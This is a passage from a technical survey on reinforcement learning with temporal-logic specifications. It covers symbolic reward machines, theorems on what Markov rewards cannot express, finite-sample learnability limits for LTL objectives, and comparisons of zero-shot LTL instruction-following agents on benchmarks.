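Standard simulators give the agent a state and a reward but no labels, so users must write a labelling function before they can use a reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the labels with conditions on the state. Where an ordinary machine has a transition for the event "office", a symbolic one might have a transition for 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6. Exactly one transition must apply in every possible state.

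If the designer supplies the symbolic machine, learning works as in QRM, with the same guarantee for finite environments. In the experiments, the two algorithms produced identical results when started from the same random seed, as expected, because the conditions inside the machine replace the labelling function. Both performed far better than a standard neural-network learner given the last 100 states in place of memory.

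If no machine is available, a second algorithm, LSRM, builds one from contradictions between predicted and observed rewards, much as JIRP does. The designer gives LSRM either a list of possible conditions or a template, such as "x lies between two numbers and y lies between two numbers", for which a solver finds the numbers. LSRM converges to an equivalent machine if the template can express the true conditions and the agent observes every sequence of states infinitely often.

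Krug and Neider tested LSRM on a version of OfficeWorld in which the robot received rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching three places in order. With discrete cells, LSRM learned an optimal policy and a machine that gave the same rewards as the true one on every possible run. With continuous positions, the policy was good but not optimal. In the version with templates, the learned boundaries of the first place were off by at most about 0.002 of a cell, so the machine could still give the wrong reward when the robot stood almost exactly on the edge. Results were also good but not optimal on a modified mountain-car task, in which a car must climb one hill, come almost to rest in the valley and then climb the other hill.

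The templates suit environments whose state consists of a few meaningful numbers, such as a position and a speed. They are less suited to a robot that sees through a camera, because no single pixel represents "coffee", and checking whether a pixel's brightness falls within an interval is a poor substitute for a coffee detector.

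## 2021 to 2024: proofs of what rewards cannot express and what agents cannot learn

Reinforcement learning rests on an assumption called the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. Under this hypothesis, any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is also enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. Their examples include a squirrel that maximises the food it eats and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. The robot would have to perceive, remember and plan to keep a real kitchen clean, so it could acquire these abilities without a separate goal for each.

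The argument starts from a suitable reward and asks what an agent would learn from it. Whether a suitable reward exists for every task is a separate question, and Singh and Precup were also among the seven researchers who examined it the same year. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

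- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should earn the highest return while every other policy earns less;
- an ordering of policies, for example into excellent ones, passable ones and ones to avoid;
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can also take into account how the agent reaches a goal.

They proved that for each of these meanings there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their analysis covers only memoryless, deterministic policies, which excludes the coffee trip in the corridor because it requires opposite moves in the same cell. The theorem therefore shows that Markov rewards can fail to capture a task even when every acceptable policy is memoryless.

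### A robot that should clean exactly one of two rooms

The proof needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and either cleans or rests on each visit. It has four policies: clean both rooms, only room 1, only room 2, or neither. Let a be the total discounted reward it collects in room 1 if it always cleans there, and a′ the total if it always rests there. Let b and b′ be the same totals for room 2.

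| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Clean both | a + b |
| Clean only room 1 | a + b′ |
| Clean only room 2 | a′ + b |
| Clean neither | a′ + b′ |

If Alice has two rooms and wants at least one clean, the three policies that clean at least one room are acceptable and should earn the same total reward. If a and b are the rewards for cleaning each room, and a′ and b′ are the rewards for leaving each one dirty, then a + b = a + b′ = a′ + b. This implies a = a′ and b = b′, so the lazy policy, which cleans neither room, earns the same total. Any rewards that make the three acceptable policies optimal therefore make the lazy policy optimal too.

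Alice can avoid this problem by accepting unequal returns, as long as every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. If each cleaning gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts in room 1, the four policies have returns of 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0.

This does not help if she wants exactly one clean room. The two acceptable policies together earn a + b′ + a′ + b, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of rewards or discount factor can make each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the agent may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

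Some of the inexpressible tasks are less interesting. For example, two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches always earn the same reward, so no reward function can favour one over the other.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also devised an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows.

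1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight according to the discount factor. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards.
2. List the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and compute their frequencies too.
3. Write down the conditions that all acceptable policies earn the same and that each policy on the list earns less by at least some margin ε.
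4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is 0, no reward captures the task.

With 12 states and four actions, there are almost 17 million deterministic policies, but only 36 of them differ from a given policy in exactly one state. Checking these neighbours is enough because an agent can make any suboptimal policy optimal by changing the action in one state at a time, with each change improving the policy. A series of such changes that leads from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must include an unacceptable neighbour of an acceptable policy.

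The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task, but the task has to list the policies explicitly, and that list may be enormous. The designer also needs the transition probabilities, which reinforcement learning normally treats as unknown. A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, and for some tasks Alice can find a reward for each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If the rewards must come from a finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

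To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the researchers caution that this trend may depend on the environments they chose. The sets were also generated at random rather than sampled from what people ask for, so the results do not measure how often the problem arises in practice.

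Another experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. The task had two acceptable policies, both so cautious that an agent next to the fire steers away from it and relies on slipping to make progress. Q-learning with a reward from the algorithm quickly found one of them. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The comparison favours the computed reward, since the algorithm that produced it had been given the acceptable policies.

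### Several objectives, risk and the ability to go back

In a complex environment, an agent rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore treats a task as an ordering of all policies and studies three kinds of task that people might want to set.

The first kind combines several objectives. Suppose each policy of a delivery robot has one score for deliveries and another for safety, each the expected return of its own reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can replace the two rewards only if the designer ranks policies by a weighted sum of the scores. A manager might instead care only about safety when the safety score is below 90, and only about deliveries once it reaches 90. No weighted sum gives this ranking, because deliveries make no difference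 below 90 and extra safety makes none above it, so both weights would have to be zero and all policies would tie. A single Markov reward also cannot express strict priorities or a ranking of policies by their worst score, except in degenerate cases, such as when one objective makes the other irrelevant.

Attitudes to risk cause a related difficulty. An ordinary agent prefers a 50% chance of a return of 11 to a certain return of 5, because the expected value of the gamble is 5.5. Economists describe a more cautious person with a function that flattens out, such as the square root. The certain return is then worth √5 = 2.24 and the gamble only 0.5 × √11 = 1.66. A designer might hope to find a new Markov reward whose return is the square root of the old one. Skalse and Abate showed that this is impossible for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all runs in the same way,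 their returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

G₁ = b · G₂ + a, with b > 0,

and rescaling returns like this never changes which gamble an agent prefers. A Markov reward pays the same for an event however much the agent has already earned, whereas under the square root the first five points are worth more than the next five. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including sequences that a particular environment rules out. If each state can only be reached in one way, a suitable reward can exist, but its designer must know the environment in detail.

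Skalse and Abate's remaining kind of task concerns what the agent could do, as in "You should always be able to return to the start." If a building has a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot, the designer can enforce this instruction by penalising the robot for entering the storeroom. In another building, where the door opens from both sides, the same penalty would forbid harmless visits. Skalse and Abate proved that for any given environment, some Markov reward ranks policies as the instruction does, but that no single reward does so in all environments unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible.

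LTL has the same gap, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. G F start requires the robot to keep returning to the start, which is stronger than requiring that it always be able to return. Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic (CTL) can express the instruction as AG EF start, which means that from every state the robot can reach, some continuation leads back to the start. Such requirements could help a robot that trains in an imperfect simulator. If the simulator underestimates a risk, a robot that has learned to avoid states close to danger is less likely to be harmed than one that has learned to avoid only the danger itself.

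### Replies in defence of rewards

For any memoryless deterministic policy, a Markov reward that gives 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise makes that policy optimal. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore reply that rewards are enough, since a designer needs only one good policy. Skalse and Abate make this point and say that if a task only requires one good policy, the question of what rewards can express becomes rather trivial. In the two-room example, Alice could reward cleaning in room 1 and resting in room 2, and the robot would clean exactly one room. But a designer who can write down the right action in every state doesn't need a learning agent. Alice would also have to choose the room in advance, even if the other one turned out to be much easier to clean.

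Adding memory to the state is a stronger reply. If the state records whether the robot has cleaned room 1 in the current round, Alice can give a reward of 1 at the end of every round in which it has cleaned exactly one room. More generally, if the state contains the whole run so far, a reward on the last step can reproduce any numerical ranking of runs of a fixed length. Memory also lets rewards express caution about risk. In a task that ends and has no discounting, the state can include the running total of the original reward, and at each step the agent can receive the increase in the square root of that total.

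Abel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but restrict their question to a fixed set of states. They point out that the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With four actions, there are more than a million possible action sequences of ten steps. An automaton avoids this growth by recording only what the task requires.

The most general defence is *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), in which Michael Bowling and colleagues work out what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice between gambles. The preferences must rank any two options, they must not run in circles, small changes in probability must not cause sudden jumps, and mixing two options with the same third one must not reverse their order. The added condition concerns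 time. It requires that each possible event have a fixed factor γ, such that if the event comes before two possible futures A and B, it multiplies the difference in value between them by γ:

value(event, then A) − value(event, then B) = γ · (value(A) − value(B)).

Preferences that meet all five conditions correspond to a Markov reward with a discount factor that may vary between events. Skalse and Abate note that the framework covers discounted, average and episodic rewards.

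The condition on time explains what goes wrong in the corridor. Two possible futures are "walk straight to the office" and "fetch coffee, then go to the office". At the start, only the second completes the errand. Once the agent has visited the coffee machine, both do, and the direct walk is better because it is shorter. If only positions are described, the visit has reversed the preference between the same two futures, which a positive factor cannot do. If the description also includes whether the agent has the coffee, the futures before and after the visit are no longer the same, and the conflict disappears.

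### What memory cannot repair

Rewards still cannot express limits on how often something happens across many runs, even with unlimited memory. Suppose a robot makes one delivery per run and can take either a fast corridor with a 2% risk of collision or a slow one with no risk. The manager allows collisions in at most 1% of runs, so the best permitted policy is to choose the fast corridor at random half the time. Under any reward that makes this mixture optimal, both corridors must have the same expected return. Always taking the fast one is then optimal too, although it breaks the limit. Recording the history does not help because no single run violates the rule. The manager's preferences also conflict with the axiom about mixing, which implies that anyone who prefers the mixture to the slow corridor must prefer the fast corridor to both.

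Instructions that require the agent to remain able to return are also still a problem, since a record of what the agent did does not show what it could have done. The designer can add a proposition such as "there is a way back from here", but computing whether it is true requires knowledge of the environment.

These limits apply to a single reward, and agents can still learn such tasks by other means. Skalse and Abate list algorithms for tasks that involve constraints, strict priorities, risk and some requirements about what is possible. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), a direct response to Silver and his co-authors, Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that agents with several separate rewards are a better foundation for general intelligence.

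The problem of the two corridors does not arise for an LTL instruction if the aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Each run counts as 1 if it satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not, and the probability is the average of these values. The remaining difficulties come from runs that have no time limit and from transition probabilities that neither the designer nor the agent knows.

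### Discounted rewards for an unknown environment

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a program can translate a formula into a reward using only the states, actions and labels, without knowing the transition probabilities. The translation must ensure that, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

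They proved that no such translation into discounted rewards exists even for F goal. In their counterexample, the agent chooses between two options. The first takes it to the goal at once with probability p and otherwise leaves it stuck. The second puts it in a state where, at each step, it stays with probability q and otherwise moves to the goal.

If q is exactly 1, the agent never leaves the waiting room, so the reward has to favour the gamble when p is high. If q is slightly below 1, the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually, so the reward should favour the waiting room. But discounting makes the return depend almost entirely on the early steps, when the agent will probably still be waiting in either case.

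Suppose the reward is 1 for arrival, the discount factor is 0.99, and q = 0.999. The waiting room is then worth about 0.09 and a gamble with p = 0.9 is worth 0.9, so the agent chooses the gamble, which fails one time in ten. Raising the discount factor to 0.99999 makes the waiting room worth 0.99, and the agent chooses it instead. But if q is then 0.999999, the value falls back to 0.09 and the agent gambles again. The two-route example had the same problem with one pair of routes, and by the theorem, no reward avoids it for all probabilities. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so no reward machine can solve the problem, however many states it has.

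The theorem assumes that the environment stays the same apart from a memory for the reward. A designer may also change the environment that the learning algorithm experiences, as Hahn and colleagues did when they added a sink. Alur and colleagues call this a sampling-based reduction, since a program can simulate the new environment by sampling the old one. Such a reduction can preserve optimal policies for a suitable value of its parameter. It is also robust if policies close to optimal for the reward are close to optimal for the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that no reduction from F goal or G ¬lab to discounted rewards is robust. Robustness matters because a learning algorithm usually has to stop at a policy that is only close to optimal.

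### No fixed number of trials is enough

Researchers often want a guarantee that an agent will learn a good policy after a known amount of experience. In the standard version, called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct"), the user chooses a tolerance for how far a policy may fall short of the best one, and a permitted probability of failure. The probability that the algorithm outputs a policy outside the tolerance more than N times must be no higher than the user permitted. N may depend on the number of states and actions, the length of the formula and the user's two choices, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, where the agent can ignore the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its value.

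Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin, in *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable* (2021), proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Coffee within two steps", written coffee ∨ X coffee ∨ X X coffee, meets this condition. F coffee and G ¬lab do not, because the coffee or the violation may come after any fixed number of steps.

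One very rare transition can decide the outcome of an endless run. Suppose an agent is instructed to get out eventually and must choose between two waiting rooms, with no chance to switch later. The exit in one room opens with a probability of one in a million at each step, and the exit in the other never opens. The right choice satisfies the instruction with probability 1 and the wrong choice with probability 0. After 10,000 steps of training, there is still a 99% chance that the agent has not seen either exit open, in which case it can only guess. For any larger number of training steps, a rarer opening creates the same problem.

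The problem disappears with a limit of 100 steps. Even the better room then gives the agent at most a 0.01% chance of getting out, so choosing the wrong room lowers that chance by at most 0.01 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to a prohibition if the exit is replaced with a rare slip into the lab, which is unlikely within 100 steps but certain to happen in an endless run. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for prohibitions such as G ¬lab or for reaching a goal.

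The theorem shows that no fixed amount of training is enough to learn a near-best policy in every environment of a given size. An agent may still learn the best policy eventually, and it may learn quickly in an environment without rare, decisive transitions. But a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities cannot conclude from any amount of successful training that the policy is close to the best.

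### Giving late events less weight

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable*, described objectives for which a finite-sample guarantee is possible. The main requirement is continuity, which means that for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the score by no more than that tolerance. Discounted rewards meet this requirement. The formula "F goal" (eventually reach the goal) does not, since two runs may be identical for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

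The simplest way to meet the requirement is a deadline, although a good policy may then depend on the time left.

Discounted LTL gradually reduces the weight of later events. A tutorial outline by Jothimurugan and colleagues for a 2023 conference still listed discounting in LTL as future work on finite-sample guarantees. Later that year, Alur and several co-authors worked it out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. A formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. With discount factor γ, F goal has the value γᵏ if the agent first reaches the goal at step k, and G ¬lab has the value 1 − γᵏ if the agent first enters the lab at step k. When all operators use the same discount factor, a program can translate the formula into a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards.

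Discounting changes what the instruction means. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays out of the lab for 1,000 steps and then walks in scores 0.99996 on G ¬lab. This may be acceptable for a task that somebody will have ended by then, but not for a permanent safety rule. As in geometric LTL, the written instruction includes a preference about time that the person may not have.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

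In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023), Cameron Voloshin, Abhinav Verma and Yisong Yue keep the original meaning of LTL and change when discounting applies. The agent earns 1 for each visit to an accepting state of the automaton, and the discount factor takes effect only at these visits. Steps between visits cost nothing, so a run with k visits is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

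In the mailroom example with γ = 0.99, the gamble had a higher value than the reliable policy under ordinary discounting. Under eventual discounting, the reliable policy has a value of 100 and the gamble 50, so the agent prefers the reliable policy.

Up to the constant factor 1 − γ, this return equals the probability of reaching Hahn and colleagues' sink when ζ = γ. Eventual discounting therefore shares the sink's weaknesses, including undeserved credit for an agent that stops after many visits and a threshold for γ that depends on the environment. The agent also has no reason to hurry, since waiting is not penalized, and the theorem about rare transitions still applies.

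### Knowing how rare a transition can be

Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. Alur and colleagues mention several algorithms with finite-sample guarantees that hold when certain properties of the transition probabilities are known, such as a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition.

If the limit is 0.01, an agent that tries an action 459 times in the same state has a 99% chance of seeing any given transition that the action can cause. In the waiting rooms, it could then conclude with reasonable confidence which exit never opens. With a limit of one in a million, the same confidence requires about 4.6 million tries, and the agent has to repeat this for every state and action that matters. A designer can easily state the limit for a simulator whose code specifies the probabilities. For a real building, the designer would have to know the probability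 of the rarest relevant event, which is difficult to establish by observation.

### Average rewards

Average rewards, which do not favour early success, work for F goal. A reward machine can give a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. A run that reaches the goal has a long-run average reward of 1, even if it takes a million steps to get there, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying F goal. Alur and colleagues proved that the same approach works for prohibitions.

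It fails for G F mailroom if the machine reads only labels and has to work in every environment. Such a machine must give a higher average reward when the robot is always in the mailroom than when it never is. But the machine has finitely many states, so during a long absence it eventually repeats a loop, with the same average reward as if the robot never came back. If the robot keeps returning but its visits are rare enough, its average reward is close to that of a robot that never visits, even though it satisfies the instruction. An agent then prefers a policy that visits at every step but has a small chance of never reaching the mailroom over one that always keeps returning but visits rarely.

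Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that one can, for all LTL formulas, and that building it does not require the transition probabilities. An agent can therefore learn an optimal policy in the limit. The translation cannot provide a general finite-sample guarantee, because the theorem of Yang, Littman and Carbin applies however the designer computes the reward.

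*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) considers an agent that learns during one uninterrupted run, without returning to a starting state. Its method applies to instructions that no finite sequence of events can violate. G F mailroom qualifies, because the robot can always resume its visits, but G ¬lab does not. The agent can also pursue a separate average reward, such as one for saving energy, but only through policies that are most likely to satisfy the formula. The method converges if the agent can get from every state to every other. The two waiting rooms do not meet this condition, because the agent cannot undo a wrong choice there.

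## 2020 to 2026: training one agent to carry out instructions it has not seen

Most agents described so far learn a policy for one formula or for a fixed list of formulas. If the instruction changes from "coffee, then the office" to "tea, then the mailroom", the agent must be retrained. The 2018 agent of Toro Icarte and colleagues shared subtasks between instructions, but Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that it could not generalise to new instructions and might have to learn a number of policies exponential in the length of the longest formula. From 2020, researchers instead trained a single policy that takes both the formula and an observation of the environment as input. They aimed for zero-shot execution, which means carrying out an instruction that did not occur in training, without further training.

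### Training tasks written by a program

An agent needs practice on many instructions to learn to follow instructions in general. If the instructions are in English, people have to write each one and a reward function for it, and repeat the work for every new environment. With LTL, a program can write the instruction by assembling a random formula from the vocabulary, and it can compute the reward because the meaning of the operators determines which traces satisfy the formula. In Vaezipoor and colleagues' experiments, every episode begins with a new random formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 as soon as its trace satisfies the formula or −1 as soon as the trace violates it, and the episode then ends.

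One of their task families combines several sequences that the agent may work through in parallel, such as "C, A, B in that order, and D, A in that order". Visiting D, C, A, B fulfils both. The family contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ different tasks. A billion training episodes would cover fewer than one in 10³⁰ of them, so almost every formula the agent meets is new to it. But every formula draws on the same 12 letters and the same few patterns, so the agent has to generalise to new combinations of familiar parts.

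### LTL2Action

LTL2Action, by Vaezipoor and colleagues, uses progression to update the formula after each step, so the agent receives only what remains to be done. The agent learns in an enlarged MDP, called a Taskable MDP, that pairs each environment state with the current formula instead of an automaton state. This MDP includes every formula the program may draw and every formula that progression can produce from those. Different instructions can leave the same remainder, so practice on one also helps with the other, as it did for the 2018 agent.

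Their main theorem is that the best policy based only on the current pair achieves the same expected discounted return as the best policy based on the entire history. The network therefore needs no memory of its own. An earlier agent, developed by Kuo and colleagues in 2020, kept the original formula and used a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) to keep track of what it had already done.

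The theorem is about discounted return, so the agent can still prefer a short risky route to a long safe one. In one of the test environments the discount factor was 0.94, and a success 20 steps away was worth 0.29. The theorem also describes the optimal policy, which a neural network may not find. The agent would never receive a reward for a task that never ends, such as G F mailroom, because progression leaves the formula unchanged.

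LTL2Action represents the formula as a tree and encodes it with a graph neural network. In the tree for F(red ∧ F green), the outer F is at the top and ∧ is below it. Below ∧ are "red" and the inner F, which has "green" below it. Each node starts with a list of numbers that identifies its operator or proposition. In every round, each node combines its numbers with those of the nodes directly below it. After three rounds, information about "green" has reached the top node, whose numbers now represent the whole formula. The network uses different weights for the left and right branches of an operator, because ¬lab U delivered and delivered U ¬lab mean different things.

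The researchers also pretrained this part of the network on a game without an environment. At each step the agent makes one proposition true, and it tries to fulfil the formula in as few steps as possible. Agents that started with the pretrained network learned faster.

The main tests used LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid in which each of 12 letters appears twice. The table gives the average reward on tasks with forbidden letters. This average equals the share of tasks the agent completed minus the share it violated.

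| Agent | Tasks like those in training | Sequences up to twice as long | Three parallel sequences instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Myopic agent | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Progression made the largest difference, and the graph network helped mainly with longer sequences. The myopic agent received only a list of which propositions would advance the formula and which would violate it. On the tasks without forbidden letters, it completed nearly all the tasks the graph network did, even when the sequences were three times as long as in training. It took slightly longer, with a discounted return of 0.40 against 0.47 on tasks like those in training. In a grid where the agent can reach every letter from every other, pursuing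 one subgoal at a time adds a few steps but does little other harm.

### Two doors that lock

The disadvantage can be much greater in other environments. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms whose doors lock as soon as the agent enters. Both rooms have a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The instruction is "blue, then red" half of the time and "blue, then green" the other half.

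A myopic policy receives the same subgoal, blue, under both instructions, so it must behave in the same way under both. Suppose it enters the room with the red square with probability p. It then succeeds with probability p if the instruction ends in red and 1 − p if it ends in green, for an average of

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. More training cannot raise this figure, because the information that would settle the choice isn't in the policy's input. LTL2Action receives the whole formula and learned to choose the right door every time.

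Here a myopic choice makes the errand impossible, whereas the detour to the wrong coffee machine in the section on reward machines only made it longer.

### What the successors give the policy

Later methods differ mainly in how they describe the task to the policy. Nearly all of them first translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, so they can also handle tasks that never end. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplemented six of the methods in one program and compared them. The table shows what each of the six passes to the policy for the instruction ¬lab U (coffee ∧ F office), "fetch coffee without entering the lab first, then go to the office", assuming no two of these propositions hold at once.

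| Method | Input to the policy at the start |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action (2021) | The tree of the whole formula |
| GCRL-LTL (2023) | Coffee |
| DeepLTL (2025) | Reach {coffee}, avoid {lab}; then reach {office} |
| GenZ-LTL (2025) | Reach coffee, avoid lab, with sensor readings rearranged to match |
| SemLTL (2026) | A list of numbers that summarises the automaton's current state |
| StructLTL (2026) | The same steps as DeepLTL, written as Boolean formulas |

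**GCRL-LTL** trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time and never shows it a formula. When an instruction arrives, the program lists the paths through the automaton that lead to acceptance and estimates how promising each step is. It chooses the path whose estimates have the largest product, which it finds by minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms. For example, it prefers a path with estimates of 0.7 and 0.7 (product 0.49) to one with 0.9 and 0.5 (product 0.45). The program considers the whole task when it chooses a path, but it then gives the policy only the first proposition on that path. To avoid the lab, the program blocks the action that the policy would take to reach it. This works only with discrete actions.

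**DeepLTL** gives the policy the remaining path as a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. A recurrent network processes the sequence backwards, so that the current step comes last and has the most direct influence. The agent trains on random sequences rather than formulas. For a new instruction, it extracts the possible sequences from the automaton and chooses the one with the highest expected return.

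**GenZ-LTL** returns to giving the policy a single subgoal at a time. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Subgoal at a Time* that the number of possible subgoals grows too quickly for a policy to learn them separately. A direct encoding needs |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, where |AP| is the number of propositions, which comes to 264 bits for eight propositions and more than a million for 20. But once the subgoal is fixed, the policy only needs to know whether to reach or avoid a zone, not its colour. If the robot has a distance sensor for each colour, the program can pass on the readings for the wanted colour and merge those for all forbidden colours by taking the smallest distance in each direction. The policy then solves the same problem however many colours there are.

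The reduction requires observations with a separate part for each proposition, all from the same kind of sensor, and someone has to design the merging rule. Guo and colleagues also treat avoidance as a constraint instead of a penalty, since one forbidden step makes the instruction impossible to fulfil. A second network estimates the worst future violation, and training maximises progress only among behaviours that network predicts to be safe. If the agent fails to reach a subgoal within a time limit, it switches to another that would also advance the task.

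**SemLTL** describes each automaton state by features of the formulas that remain to be fulfilled. States in different automata get the same description if their remaining formulas are equivalent, so the policy can reuse what it has learned. The policy acts directly on the description of the current state, without searching for paths.

### From four assignments to "a and not c"

Jackermeier and colleagues designed StructLTL for environments where several propositions can be true at once. In their example there are four propositions, a, b, c and d, and the automaton advances if the label is any of

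{a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}.

DeepLTL would treat these as four separate items. StructLTL uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from circuit design, to look for the shortest Boolean formula that is true for exactly these labels. The algorithm writes each label out in full, then merges pairs that differ in a single proposition.

1. {a} is a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d, and {a, b} is a ∧ b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d. They differ only in b, so together they amount to a ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d.
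2. {a, d} and {a, b, d} also differ only in b, and together they amount to a ∧ ¬c ∧ d.
3. These two results differ only in d, which leaves a ∧ ¬c.

If a means "in the office" and c means "carrying a crate", the subgoal is to be in the office without a crate, whatever b and d are. A policy that has learned "in the office" and "without a crate" separately may be able to combine them. Following the formula's structure, the network first combines the propositions joined by "and", then the alternatives joined by "or". An attention mechanism lets later subgoals modify the description of the current one, giving less weight to those further ahead.

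In one test, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in a simulated warehouse on subgoals that joined at most two conditions, then gave them six tasks with subgoals that joined three. Depending on the task, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, DeepLTL in 4% to 78%, and GenZ-LTL in 45% to 77%. GenZ-LTL was run without its sensor reduction, which does not apply in the warehouse.

All of these methods still use a fixed vocabulary. **PlatoLTL**, which Cloete and colleagues proposed in 2026, replaces isolated symbols with parameterised predicates so that a policy can generalise to symbols it has not seen. For instance, a vocabulary could have one predicate "at" that takes a position as its parameter, instead of unrelated propositions for shelf 1 and shelf 2. Vaezipoor and colleagues had earlier reported preliminary experiments with a similar idea, in which they replaced each proposition's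 arbitrary code with a description of its features.

### A controlled comparison

Each of these methods performed well in its developers' own tests, but those tests used different tasks, training schedules and code. SpecRLBench, a benchmark from April 2026, standardised several of the environments and tasks but ran each method in its original code. JAXOLOTL, which followed in September, uses shared components for everything except the features that distinguish the methods. It runs on a graphics processor and trains ten GenZ-LTL agents in 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original program. This speed makes repeated training practical, which matters because two runs of the same method can produce very different policies. Jackermeier and colleagues trained ten policies per method and environment and tested each for 512 episodes on every task.

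The four environments are LetterWorld; ZoneEnv, where a small robot drives between coloured zones; FrankaZoneEnv, where a simulated robot arm moves its hand into coloured spheres; and the warehouse, where a robot carries vases and crates. The table gives average success rates on tasks that end. A dash means the method does not apply.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | FrankaZoneEnv | Warehouse |
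|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | – |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observation | 99% | 100% | 100% | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full observation | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |

The middle rates for the robot arm are too uncertain to rank. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GCRL-LTL's 55% extends 27 percentage points in either direction. The high scores of StructLTL and of GenZ-LTL with a reduced observation are much more stable.

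LTL2Action does far worse on JAXOLOTL than in its own paper. The paper's test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks or were larger versions of them, whereas JAXOLOTL's are hand-picked and more varied. Jackermeier and colleagues think the method's main drawback is that the policy has to learn what the temporal operators mean, which the later methods leave to the automaton. The same Oxford group developed DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL as well as the benchmark. It compared its versions of the methods with the originals in ZoneEnv, and final success rates differed by at most 1.1 percentage points, although for LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL it used published figures rather than rerunning the original code. GenZ-LTL, which came from another group, has the best results in three of the four environments.

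For endless tasks, the researchers counted how often the automaton accepted within an episode of fixed length, which measures only how well an agent performs the task for a limited time. On patrols between zones, GenZ-LTL with a reduced observation completed the most rounds. On instructions to reach a zone and stay there, StructLTL had the highest count, with about 573 acceptances per episode in ZoneEnv compared with 30 for GCRL-LTL.

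### Conveyor belts and disappearing zones

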